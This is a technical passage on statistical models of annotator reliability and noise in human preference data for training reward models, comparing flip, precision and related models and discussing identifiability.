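Liu, Cai and colleagues say that a golden question should have a nearly certain answer. It should also look like the ordinary items, because annotators who can recognize golden questions will pay attention only to those. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, because annotators can identify and game a small set more easily.

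Finding golden questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers rank unlabeled pairs by how far a reward model's predicted choice probability is from ½ and take the pairs that are furthest away. Human experts can then remove any bad ones. To test this, they ran a public reward model on six human-labeled data sets. On most of them, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. But a developer who skips the expert review risks making the check circular. If the reward model learned from pooled labels that longer answers are better, annotators may score well on some golden questions because they share that bias.

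An experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, compared these questions with a common survey attention check that tells people which option to select. Among the 90 annotators in the results, those who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider for the realistic questions than for the explicit instructions. The sample is small, but the result supports giving each annotator a reliability score, because performance on a few items predicted performance on others.

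Golden questions mainly detect inattention and may miss a lack of discernment. Suppose two annotators both read everything, but one has precision 1 and the other has precision 0.5. On a question with a reward gap of 8, they are right 99.97% and 98.2% of the time, so even 100 such questions would barely distinguish them. With a gap of 2.4, the rates are 92% and 77%, and this gap is the most informative for an annotator with precision near 1. The advice to use near-certain answers is therefore right if annotators either pay attention or guess, but if they differ in how well they can judge, some questions should be harder. The developer would then need to know how large the reward gaps are, as well as which response is better.

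Any check may also change the behavior it measures, especially if pay depends on it. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a company that pays a bonus to annotators who score above a set mark. As the number of checked items, n, grows, annotators well above the mark become almost certain to pass, so they benefit from reducing their effort until they are just above it. The company's loss, compared with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly, shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks faster, as 1/n, when pay is proportional to the agreement rate. Both results assume that annotators dislike risk and choose their effort to maximize their own benefit.

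### Inconsistency in existing data

Most preference data sets contain no deliberate repeats, so there is little direct evidence of how consistent annotators are. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs with similar meanings that the same person had rated. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

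| Data set | Inconsistent pairs | Rate | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

From the last column, the researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator and not confined to a few bad ones.

One person in PRISM rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. In PluriHarms, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

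These cases suggest that some ratings carry almost no information, but the overall rates are hard to interpret. The PRISM rate depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%. In that analysis, identical prompts received inconsistent scores 54.8% of the time, and pairs with similarity between 0.6 and 0.9 did so about 52% of the time. If the scores reflected unstable reactions to the same content, identical prompts should get more consistent scores than loosely related ones. A likely explanation is that the responses differed, which would justify different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 also came from the same model.

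Those 44 are true repeats. Their scores differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers judged that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real preference. But the researchers selected these cases because their scores were inconsistent, so the analysis can't show how often people contradict themselves when they see exactly the same thing again, which is the rate needed to estimate η(1 − δ).

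The PluriHarms rate rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other. An annotator who rated the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would still count as inconsistent in the table above. When the researchers counted only differences of more than 30 points on the three equivalent pairs and more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the other four, the rate fell to 11.6%.

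All of these figures also concern ratings, not comparisons. People may use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next and still choose the same response from a pair. An annotator shown two polite greetings might well choose at random, but the Bradley-Terry model already predicts this when the reward gap is zero. Very unstable ratings of a greeting are therefore weak evidence that the same person would be unreliable on comparisons where the responses really differ.

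### Inconsistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that in PluriHarms, less consistent annotators judged prompts to be less harmful. They used a different measure of consistency for this analysis. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are as scattered as their ratings overall. The more consistent annotators, those with ratios below the median, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

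Random noise alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. If each rating is the annotator's true opinion plus an error that averages zero, noisier annotators have more scattered ratings but the same mean, because the errors cancel out over many items. Pure guessing can shift the mean, because guesses spread evenly over the scale average 50. But if careful annotators average 65, a group whose mean is 13.2 points lower because of guessing would have to guess on a share of items about 88 percentage points higher than theirs. A gap of this size suggests that the two groups have different standards, or that the measure of inconsistency is itself related to strictness.

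The measure may make strict annotators look consistent because they put nearly everything on a dangerous theme at the top of the scale. It never compares two ratings of the same prompt, and prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. Someone who rates five prompts about self-harm between 90 and 100 will have a lower ratio than someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, even if the second set of ratings tracks the true severity perfectly.

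Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out annotators with high ratios reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful." Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These results show that filtering changes the labels, but not that it improves them. If the ratio partly measures strictness, filtering mostly replaces a panel of mixed strictness with a strict one.

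The effect on a reward model could be smaller, because a tendency to rate everything 13 points lower cancels out when an annotator compares two responses. Only leniency that favors one response over the other affects the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

To test whether developers could predict who will be inconsistent before hiring them, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the ratio for 97 PluriHarms annotators, using their age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religiosity, social media use and several psychological scores. None of these had a clear effect. One reason is that annotators differed little. Of the variance that remained in the model, about 51% was between themes and only 11% between annotators, with the rest unexplained, so personal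 traits could have accounted for at most a small part of the total. The ratios also formed a continuous spread, without a separate cluster of bad annotators that a developer could remove.

The large differences between themes may partly reflect how much the prompts on each theme vary in severity. But if people really are more consistent on some subjects than on others, a single reliability score per annotator will miss much of the variation. For example, a developer who checks annotators only on coding questions would have little basis for trusting those scores when the same annotators judge medical advice.

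## Choosing a model of annotator noise

To use a reliability score in training, a developer needs a formula for how reliability changes an annotator's choices. The attention model is one such formula. Others predict almost the same labels as the attention model on close calls but very different ones on easy pairs, so they can lead to different rewards.

### Error rates without rewards

An early model comes from medicine, where patient records contain mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. In the model, every item has a hidden true label, and every observer has a table of probabilities. The crowdsourcing company Toloka documents a version for its software in which each entry is the probability that a worker reports label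 k when the true label is c.

In a two-way comparison, the hidden label is the side of the screen with the better response. The table then has two free numbers, the rate at which the annotator picks the left response when it is better and the rate at which they pick the right response when it is better. Rates of 95% and 75% would indicate a bias toward the left. If the two rates are equal, the table reduces to a single rate q of reporting the true label.

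Each vote then has a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). Suppose two annotators with q = 0.7 choose y₁ and one with q = 0.9 chooses y₂. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of y₁ are (7/3)² to 9, or about 0.6 to 1, so y₂ is more likely to be better even though it received fewer votes.

This model needs several labels per pair. If every pair has one label and the left-right order is random, an annotator picks the left response half the time whatever q is, so the labels contain no information about q. The model also has no reward, so an annotator with q = 0.9 has a 10% chance of mislabeling any pair, whether the two responses are almost equal or far apart in quality. It outputs a list of probable winners, which does not extend to responses that nobody has labeled.

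### Flipping the label or scaling the gap

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a reward to this idea and called the result Crowd-BT. The annotator forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, then reports it with probability q and reports the opposite otherwise:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(−d).

This *flip model* is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when q = 1. The annotator chooses at random when q = ½ and reverses every preference when q = 0. When the reward gap is very large, the annotator chooses the better response with probability q, as in the model without rewards. When the gap is zero, every annotator chooses either response with probability ½.

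Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), the formula rearranges to

½ + (2q − 1)(σ(d) − ½),

which is the attention model with η = 2q − 1 and p = σ(d). Someone who judges 80% of pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest produces the same choice probabilities as someone who judges every pair with care and then presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The flip version is slightly more general, because q can be below ½.

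The flip model can work with one label per pair because the reward connects different pairs. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels on 100 items. When they drew a pair separately for each label, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of pairs correctly, against 84.9% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When 20 annotators labeled each of 200 pairs, Crowd-BT ordered 79.3% correctly and Bradley-Terry 74.5%. However, each item in the first design appeared in about 80 comparisons, whereas a response from a language model usually appears in one.

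The alternative model varies how clearly each annotator perceives the responses. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each annotator a separate precision γ. This *precision model* is the earlier formula σ(γd) with the errors that underlie Bradley-Terry, and Φ(γd/√2) with normal errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

Jin and colleagues argue that the precision model is the natural extension because it also covers rankings of three or more items, while it is unclear what flipping a ranking would mean. This matters for data like the rankings by InstructGPT's contractors. The objection is weaker if the flip model is interpreted as inattention, since an annotator can rank carefully with probability η and randomly otherwise. This reduces to the flip model when there are only two responses.

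### Errors on easy pairs

An annotator with q = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.776 both pick the better response 68.5% of the time when the gap is 1, but their rates differ at other gaps.

| Reward gap | Flip model, q = 0.9 | Precision model, γ = 0.776 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

Easy pairs are much better for telling the two noise models apart, because inattentive annotators keep making mistakes however obvious the answer is, while annotators who are merely imprecise make almost no mistakes on easy pairs. If a developer knew the gaps between responses and the two candidate parameters, a test with a 5% risk of error in each direction would need about 3,800 labels at a gap of 2, 145 at a gap of 4 and 30 at a gap of 8.

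Plotting each annotator's log-odds of choosing the better response against the reward gap, with pairs grouped by gap, shows the difference between the two models. Under the precision model, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope γ. Under the flip model, they follow a curve that starts at the origin with slope 2q − 1 (here 0.8) and levels off at ln(q/(1 − q)) (here 2.20).

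The gaps must come from a source other than the annotator's own labels, such as expert ratings or a reward fitted to the other annotators' labels. A pooled reward is a poor choice for the horizontal axis because pooling compresses large gaps. An inattentive annotator's curve could then look straight, and a precise annotator's line could bend upward.

Comparing two annotators on the same groups of pairs avoids this problem. Their log-odds of being right are proportional under the precision model, while their margins above 50% are proportional under the flip model. Suppose one annotator is right 75% of the time on hard pairs and another 65%, and the first is right 95% of the time on easy pairs. The second should then be right on 77% of the easy pairs under the flip model and 84% under the precision model.

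Some annotators may be both inattentive and imprecise. One can combine the models as ½ + η(σ(γd) − ½), whose log-odds have an initial slope of ηγ and level off at ln((1 + η)/(1 − η)). Estimating both parameters requires the same annotator to label both close calls and easy pairs.

### What the wrong model does

When the precision model is fitted to an inattentive annotator, the estimated precision depends on how difficult the pairs are. With the true gaps known, the annotator with q = 0.9 has a fitted precision of 0.78 on pairs with a gap of 1 and 0.51 on pairs with a gap of 4. An annotator who receives easier pairs will therefore look less reliable than an equally careful colleague. If q is instead fitted to an annotator whose errors follow the precision model, easier pairs make the annotator look more reliable. With a true precision of 0.776, the fitted q is 0.90 at a gap of 1 and 0.97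 at a gap of 4.

The models also differ in how strongly a label that contradicts the current reward pushes the gap down. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap measures this effect. With the parameters in the table, the derivative for a contradictory label at a gap of 1 is 0.50 under the flip model and 0.53 under the precision model. At a gap of 4, the values are 0.12 and 0.74. A surprising choice on an easy pair therefore has little effect under the flip model, which attributes it to a slip, but is strong evidence under the precision model that the gap is too large.

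The better reaction depends on whether the pair really is easy. If the annotator wasn't reading, the flip model prevents a few careless labels from shrinking large gaps. But a reward model that has learned to overrate long answers will also score some pairs as easy when they are not. The flip model then discounts the labels that could correct the error.

### Evidence from rankings

Experiments that compare the two models mostly measure how well they order items, and the models score about the same. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 judgments from 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly, a model with a variance parameter for each annotator (a form of the precision model) 68.6%, and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Jin and colleagues reanalyzed the same data using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order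 minus the share in the wrong order. They got 0.347 for the ordinary fit, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.376 for the precision model, so the two analyses rank Crowd-BT and the precision model in opposite order.

Jin and colleagues also asked 199 people which of two countries had the larger population. Judging by their scores for 15 countries, the ordinary fit ordered 92 of the 105 pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the precision model 94.

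Crowd-BT and the precision model rank items about equally well even on simulated data that follow the precision model. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations, three annotators had precision 10 and six had precision 0.25. Kendall's tau was 0.879 for the ordinary fit, 0.962 for Crowd-BT and 0.964 for the precision model. The last two are probably close because the items' true scores all lay between 0 and 1, and the models coincide for small gaps, with 2q − 1 corresponding to γ. Both models give the careless annotators less weight, which is most of what is needed to rank the items well. These results support modeling reliability, but they are weak evidence about which model estimates large gaps correctly.

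Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, where they trained a simulated walking robot on comparisons from five simulated annotators. Two annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model, two chose at random and one reversed every preference. With a separate precision for each annotator, the robot scored about 950. With a flip model on the same reward network, its score leveled off around 850 and later fell to about 700.

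The shape of the noise cannot explain this result, because both models can represent all five annotators exactly, the precision model with precisions of 1, 0 and −1 and the flip model with correct-label rates of 1, ½ and 0. The precision method also included several steps to stabilize training. Without the one that further downweights annotators whose precision is near zero, it stalled at about 550, well below the flip model. The comparison is therefore mainly about the training procedure.

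### Data without annotator identities

The choice of model also determines whether a developer can repair a pooled reward without knowing who gave each label. If the developer assigns annotators at random, a pool of flippers with label shares w_k chooses y₁ with probability

Σ w_k[q_kσ(d) + (1 − q_k)σ(−d)] = q̄σ(d) + (1 − q̄)σ(−d),

where q̄ is the average of the q_k. The pool is itself a flip model, so one extra parameter is enough to describe it.

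The earlier pool, half precision-2 annotators and half coin-flippers, is an example. With reward measured in units of the better annotators' noise, those annotators have q = 1 and the coin-flippers have q = ½, so q̄ is 0.75. The pool's choice rates were 69.0% on each of two steps and 74.1% on the whole distance, and the log-odds for the two steps did not sum to the log-odds for the whole distance. A flip model with q = 0.75 converts these rates into reward gaps of 2 for each step and 4 for the whole distance, so a single reward can fit all the pairs.

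A developer could estimate q̄ from golden questions, since the pool's average score on near-certain pairs is q̄. Knowing the individual rates would still reduce the number of labels needed. In this example, a developer who can identify the coin-flippers and drop their labels needs at most half as many labels in total for the same accuracy.

This shortcut does not work for a pool of annotators with different positive precisions, because no single γ describes the pool's choices at both small and large gaps. If annotators differ mainly in how well they can judge, it may be impossible to properly correct a data set without annotator identities.

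### Position, difficulty and topic

Inattentive people do not always choose at random. In FactorBT, a model that Bugakova and colleagues proposed in 2019 and Shejole and colleagues describe, an annotator who is not judging on the merits is swayed by features that have nothing to do with quality, such as a response's position on the screen. With η as the share of choices made on the merits, the formula is

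ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(b·x),

where x lists the irrelevant features and b is the annotator's sensitivity to them. If b is zero, this is the attention model.

Suppose an annotator with η = 0.8 picks the left response 90% of the time when not paying attention. At a gap of 2, this person is right 88.5% of the time when the better response is on the left and 72.5% when it is on the right. If the developer shuffles the order, the average is 80.5%, the same as the flip model predicts for q = 0.9. Shuffling turns position bias into ordinary noise. Modeling the bias recovers some of the lost information, and it takes almost no extra work if the developer has recorded which response was on which side.

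Length is a more difficult feature, because a longer answer can also be better. FactorBT makes sense only for features the developer is sure are irrelevant.

Shejole and colleagues also describe a model by Ferrara and colleagues (2024) for evaluators who favor items from a certain group. It adds the bias to the reward gap, giving σ(d + bias), so the bias matters less as the gap grows, whereas the bias in FactorBT persists on the easiest pairs.

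Some items are hard for everyone. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues account for this in image labeling with a model called GLAD, which sets the log-odds of a correct label equal to the labeler's expertise times the image's easiness. GLAD has no reward, but it closely resembles the precision model, in which the log-odds are precision times the reward gap. For comparisons, the reward gap already measures easiness.

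In one simulation, 50 labelers sorted 1,000 images, half of them hard. All the labelers were perfect on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but its error rates make sense only if the ratio was 1 to 25.) GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%.

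The vote weights explain the gap between the first two methods. On hard images, a good labeler's vote should count about 18 times as much as a bad one's. Dawid and Skene's method gives each labeler one accuracy for all images, here 97.5% for good labelers and 77% for bad ones, so a good labeler's vote counts only 3 times as much.

A difficulty parameter would help with pairs that are hard to judge even though the responses differ a lot in quality. For example, one of two long proofs may contain a subtle error. Annotators will split almost evenly, and an ordinary fit will give the proofs nearly equal scores. Adding an easiness factor β to the formula gives σ(γβd), but the choices on that pair depend on β and d only through their product, so the developer needs outside information about which pairs are hard to check in order to separate the two.

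Estimating an item's difficulty takes many labels, even when there is no reward to estimate as well. Whitehill and colleagues collected about 22 labels per image when they asked people to tell genuine smiles from posed ones. GLAD classified 78.1% of the images correctly, compared with 71.9% for majority vote. With only one or two labels per pair, a developer would have to predict difficulty from features of the prompt, such as its subject or length.

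An annotator's expertise can also vary by topic. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let precision depend on both the annotator and the pair. They simulated four annotators with different specialties and trained a simulated walker on their comparisons. The walker's average score was 259 when the program chose annotators at random and 890 when it always asked the most expert one. On a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much between the five runs that the improvement is less certain.

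The program in these experiments knew the annotators' true expertise, which no developer does, and the paper leaves open how to estimate it. The results also come from sending questions to the right annotators, so they do not show how much a better noise model would help with labels a developer already has. Czempin and colleagues (2025), whose work Hosseini and colleagues summarize, do learn a topic-dependent precision together with a neural reward. They assume that no precision is negative and use a trusted set of labels to choose which version of the model to keep.

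Estimating topic-dependent precision requires a lot of data. At a gap of 1, estimating a precision near 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 labels, even if the gaps are known. That comes to about 5,000 labels for 40 annotators, but about 51,000 if each annotator has a separate precision on each of 10 topics. Modeling precision as one number per annotator times one number per topic needs less data, because it has 50 parameters instead of 400. This model can represent topics that everyone finds hard, but not a programmer who is good at judging code and bad at judging poetry.

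### Ranking without a curve

If none of these formulas seems credible, a *maximum-score* method avoids the need for one. The method that Zhang and Chen tested against the Bradley-Terry fit is of this kind, and it searches for the ranking that conflicts with the fewest choices. It assumes that one true order exists and that every annotator is right more often than wrong on every pair, though how much more often can vary freely between annotators and pairs. On average, the choices on each pair then agree with the true order more often than they conflict with it, so with enough data the true order should have the fewest conflicts.

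The method gives every label equal weight, regardless of the annotator's reliability. Annotators who choose at random add noise without favoring a wrong order, but those who are usually wrong can reverse the result. The proven bound implies that the number of labels needed grows roughly as n log n/m², where n is the number of items and m is the smallest margin between the probabilities of a right and a wrong choice. If the closest pair splits 52.5% to 47.5% instead of 55% to 45%, the bound requires four times as many labels. Finding the best ranking exactly is computationally intractable for large n, so Zhang and Chen use an approximate search.

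For language models, the bigger limitation is that the output only ranks the items in the data. It assigns no reward to a new response, and it lacks the reward differences that a KL-regularized policy uses. A developer with many comparisons over a fixed set of responses, such as a test set, could still use the ranking to check a fitted reward. If the reward ranks the responses very differently, the curve assumed in fitting it may be wrong.

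The table matches suspected causes of error to models. Unless otherwise noted, each model also requires a record of who gave each label.

| Suspected cause | Model | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some annotators guess on part of their items | Flip model | Easy pairs; for a pooled fit, only the average q |
| Annotators read everything but differ in how well they judge | Precision model | Pairs with a range of moderate gaps |
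| Both of these | ½ + η(σ(γd) − ½) | Close calls and easy pairs from each annotator |
| Someone has misread the instructions and labels backward | Flip model with q < ½, or precision model with γ < 0 | A few known answers to fix the direction |
| Inattentive annotators favor one side of the screen | FactorBT | The position of each response |
| Some pairs are hard for everyone to check | Precision model with a difficulty factor | Outside information about difficulty |
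| Expertise depends on the subject | Precision by annotator and topic | Roughly 130 labels per annotator and topic |
| Unknown, and only the winner of each pair matters | Dawid and Skene's model | Several labels per pair |
| Unknown, and only the order of a fixed set matters | Maximum score | Many comparisons per item, but no annotator identities |

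## What the comparisons can and cannot determine

In the precision model, choice probabilities depend on an annotator's precision γ_k and the reward gap d only through their product. So even with many annotators, multiplying every reward by a constant c and dividing every precision by c leaves each choice probability unchanged.

The comparisons do determine ratios. If two annotators judge the same pair and pick the better response 88% and 73% of the time, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first is twice as precise as the second, whatever the reward gap between the responses. Similarly, when one annotator judges two pairs, the comparisons determine the ratio between the two reward gaps.

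The flip model avoids the ambiguity by fixing careful judgment at precision 1, but this helps only when each prompt has at least three responses. In the earlier pool of precision-2 annotators and coin-flippers, only q = 0.75 makes the two smaller gaps sum to the largest. A single pair per prompt gives only one gap, so a lower attention rate can again be mistaken for a smaller gap.

### Choosing a unit

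Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and two annotators have precisions 2 and 0.5. B is one unit more accurate than A, and C is one unit better in tone than B. Three common rules for fixing the unit give different numbers for this same situation.

| Rule | Rewards of A, B and C | Precisions |
|---|---|---|
| The first annotator's precision is 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 1.63 and 0.41 |
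| Feature weights sum to 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 4 and 1 |

In every row, the first annotator picks B over A 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. But the gap between A and C is 4, 2.45 or 1 depending on the rule, so a developer who switches rules has to change the KL coefficient λ by the same factor as the gap to get the same policy.

If one annotator's precision is set to 1, rewards are measured in units of that person's noise. Any error in that person's estimate then affects all the other numbers, so the reference should be someone who has provided many labels and does clearly better than chance. Hosseini and colleagues instead assign 1 to whichever annotator currently has the largest precision in absolute value, so the reference can change during training.

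Shejole and colleagues use the second rule. After each round of fitting, they center the rewards, rescale them to unit variance, and adjust the precisions to compensate. The unit then depends on which responses are in the data. Adding a fourth response with reward 9 would shrink the gap between A and B from 1.22 to 0.28, even though no annotator's judgment had changed. For a neural reward model, the developer would need to keep a fixed set of responses for this calculation.

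The third rule comes from *The Missing Coefficients*. Choices determine each feature's weight divided by the noise temperature, and if the weights sum to one, these quotients sum to the precision. For the first annotator in the example, both quotients are 2, so the precision is 4 and each weight is ½. The rule works only if the pairs differ in enough ways. If accuracy and tone always rose together, the choices would determine the sum of the two quotients but not each one separately.

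A penalty on large rewards cannot replace a rule that fixes the unit. Shrinking all the rewards and raising all the precisions to match reduces the penalty without worsening the fit, so the rewards drift toward zero. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the unit and also penalize both the rewards and the precisions.

### When annotators can be compared

Hosseini and colleagues give conditions under which choices determine everything else. Their theorem concerns a set of items with rewards r(i), and it requires two connected graphs, both built from annotators whose precision is not zero. In the graph of items, a line joins two items if at least one of these annotators compared them. In the graph of annotators, a line joins two people if both judged the same pair and the items in that pair have different rewards. If both graphs are connected, any two sets of parameters (r, γ) and (r′, γ′) that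 imply the same choice probabilities on all the labeled pairs satisfy

r′(i) = a·r(i) + b and γ′_k = γ_k/a

for some constants a ≠ 0 and b.

Since σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal products, so γ_k(r(i) − r(j)) = γ′_k(r′(i) − r′(j)) on every pair that annotator k judged. The new gaps on these pairs are a_k = γ_k/γ′_k times the old ones. If annotators k and l share a pair with a nonzero gap, multiplying that gap by a_k or by a_l gives the same new gap, so a_k = a_l. Chains of such pairs connect all the annotators, so they all have the same factor a. Adding up gaps along a path of items then proves the formula for r′.

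Links between annotators are needed only because the annotators' precisions are unknown. For the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a connected graph of items and one linear constraint, such as rewards that sum to zero, are enough to identify the scores.

In the design that reversed A and B under pooling, one annotator compares only A with R, and another compares only B with R. The items are connected through R, but the annotators have no pair in common, so two very different explanations fit the data perfectly.

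| | Precisions | Rewards of A, B and R | A over R, first annotator | B over R, second annotator | A over R, if the second annotator judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal annotators | 1 and 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Unequal annotators | 0.5 and 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Giving each annotator a separate precision therefore does not correct the reversal. Correcting it would require the second annotator to judge A against R. As the last column shows, about 16 such judgments would distinguish these two explanations, with at most a 5% risk of error in each direction.

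The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If one annotator compares A with B and B with C, and another compares only A with C, they share no pair. But the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so dividing the second annotator's log-odds by the sum of the first annotator's two log-odds gives the ratio of the second annotator's precision to the first's.

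This route is almost never available in preference data for language models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) counted the comparisons in its training data, which came from two public sets. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 did, and only one prompt had responses compared in a closed loop. A developer who wants to link annotators without further assumptions therefore has to give the same pair to several of them.

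Comparisons within prompts also split the graph of items into many separate pieces, at least one for each prompt. This does little harm, because the proof still gives one factor a for all the gaps if the annotators are linked. Only the constant b can differ from prompt to prompt, and that difference does not affect the best policy.

### The sign of the reward

The constant a can be negative. If precisions can be negative too, reversing the sign of every reward and every precision leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Three careful annotators and one who labels backward then give the same choice probabilities as one careful annotator and three who label backward, with the opposite reward. A policy trained on the wrong reward would learn to produce the worst responses.

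A few known answers, or one annotator whom the developer believes to be right more often than wrong, would determine the sign. TriTrust-PBRL, the precision method that Hosseini and colleagues used for their walking robot, relies on the majority instead. The paper calls each annotator's signed precision "trust". The method squeezes each trust value into the range from −1 to 1 and divides it by the largest absolute value. Separate loss terms update the reward and the trust values.

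The reward network starts at exactly zero and all annotators start with equal trust, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit that moves the reward in the direction most annotators favor. Trust then rises for annotators who agree with this reward and falls for those who disagree. If the network starts with large random rewards, the first changes in trust depend on which annotators happen to agree with a random ranking.

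To test this, the researchers simulated four annotators, each labeling 256 pairs from a separate group of items. They counted a run as correct if the fitted reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward. The table gives the share of the 200 runs that were correct.

| Annotators | Zero start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
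| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The zero start follows the majority whether or not it is right. Across every possible mixture of ten annotators, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, but was near chance when the two groups were equal in size. Random annotators had little effect unless there were many of them and the other two groups were close in size.

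When most annotators were reliable, the large random start did worse than a coin flip. This is probably because random rewards make confident predictions that the labels contradict, which lowers the trust placed in every annotator. The raw trust values start at 0.01, so one step can push them all below zero, and the reward then learns the opposite of what the annotators chose. This would also explain why the random start did better when most annotators were reversed. But with moderate initial gaps of around 0.5, which the paper describes as typical of an ordinary network, at least 92% of runs were correct in the mixtures with a reliable majority.

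The method also worked in simulated control tasks, where an agent learns from comparisons of its behavior. With three reliable annotators and one reversed, it succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a target with a robot arm. The best alternative succeeded roughly half as often, and weighting annotators equally had a success rate near zero. The methods differed less when the fourth annotator chose at random instead. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, the method scored 263 with two reliable and three random annotators. Replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the score to 533, because the method can flip reversed labels. These annotators had precisions of exactly 1, 0 or −1, which suits the model.

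No two annotators in these experiments labeled the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply here. Only the reward network linked their labels, because its parameters were fit to all of them.

### Noise that belongs to the prompt

Some prompts are harder to judge than others for everyone. If prompt x has its own noise temperature τ(x), the choice probability becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(γ_k[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/τ(x)).

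Suppose we replace the reward with r′(x, y) = c(x)r(x, y) + b(x) and the noise with τ′(x) = c(x)τ(x), where c(x) is any positive number and b(x) is any number for each prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels b(x), and dividing the gap by the noise cancels c(x), so the probability is unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that choices identify only the gap divided by the prompt's noise. Ordinary reward modeling fixes τ(x) at 1 for every prompt, so what it estimates as the gap is this quotient.

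Comparing the gap between two responses to one prompt with the gap between two responses to another requires an assumption or another kind of data. More labels, annotators or responses per prompt do not help. A developer can compare two annotators by giving them the same pair, but cannot compare two prompts by moving a pair of responses from one to the other. The order of responses within each prompt is not affected, since c(x) is positive.

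Most reward models supply one such assumption, because they compute all rewards from shared features. Suppose a one-unit difference in accuracy produces log-odds of 2 on coding prompts and 1 on medical prompts. The medical prompts are twice as noisy if accuracy adds the same reward on both topics, but equally noisy if it adds half as much on medical prompts. The approach also requires far fewer temperatures than prompts. With a free temperature for every prompt and one pair per prompt, any feature weights that favor the more popular response on every prompt would fit perfectly. Even with shared features, a flexible network can remove the assumption by identifying the topic and learning a separate reward scale for it.

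Shared features can also help to estimate annotators' precisions. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a linear reward together with a precision that depends on annotators' characteristics, such as age. To fix the unit, they require part of the precision formula to be known, nonzero, and not a combination of the other parts, whose free coefficients could otherwise absorb a change of unit. They assume that these characteristics are independent of the prompts and responses, which would be false if older annotators judged the medical prompts and younger ones judged the code.

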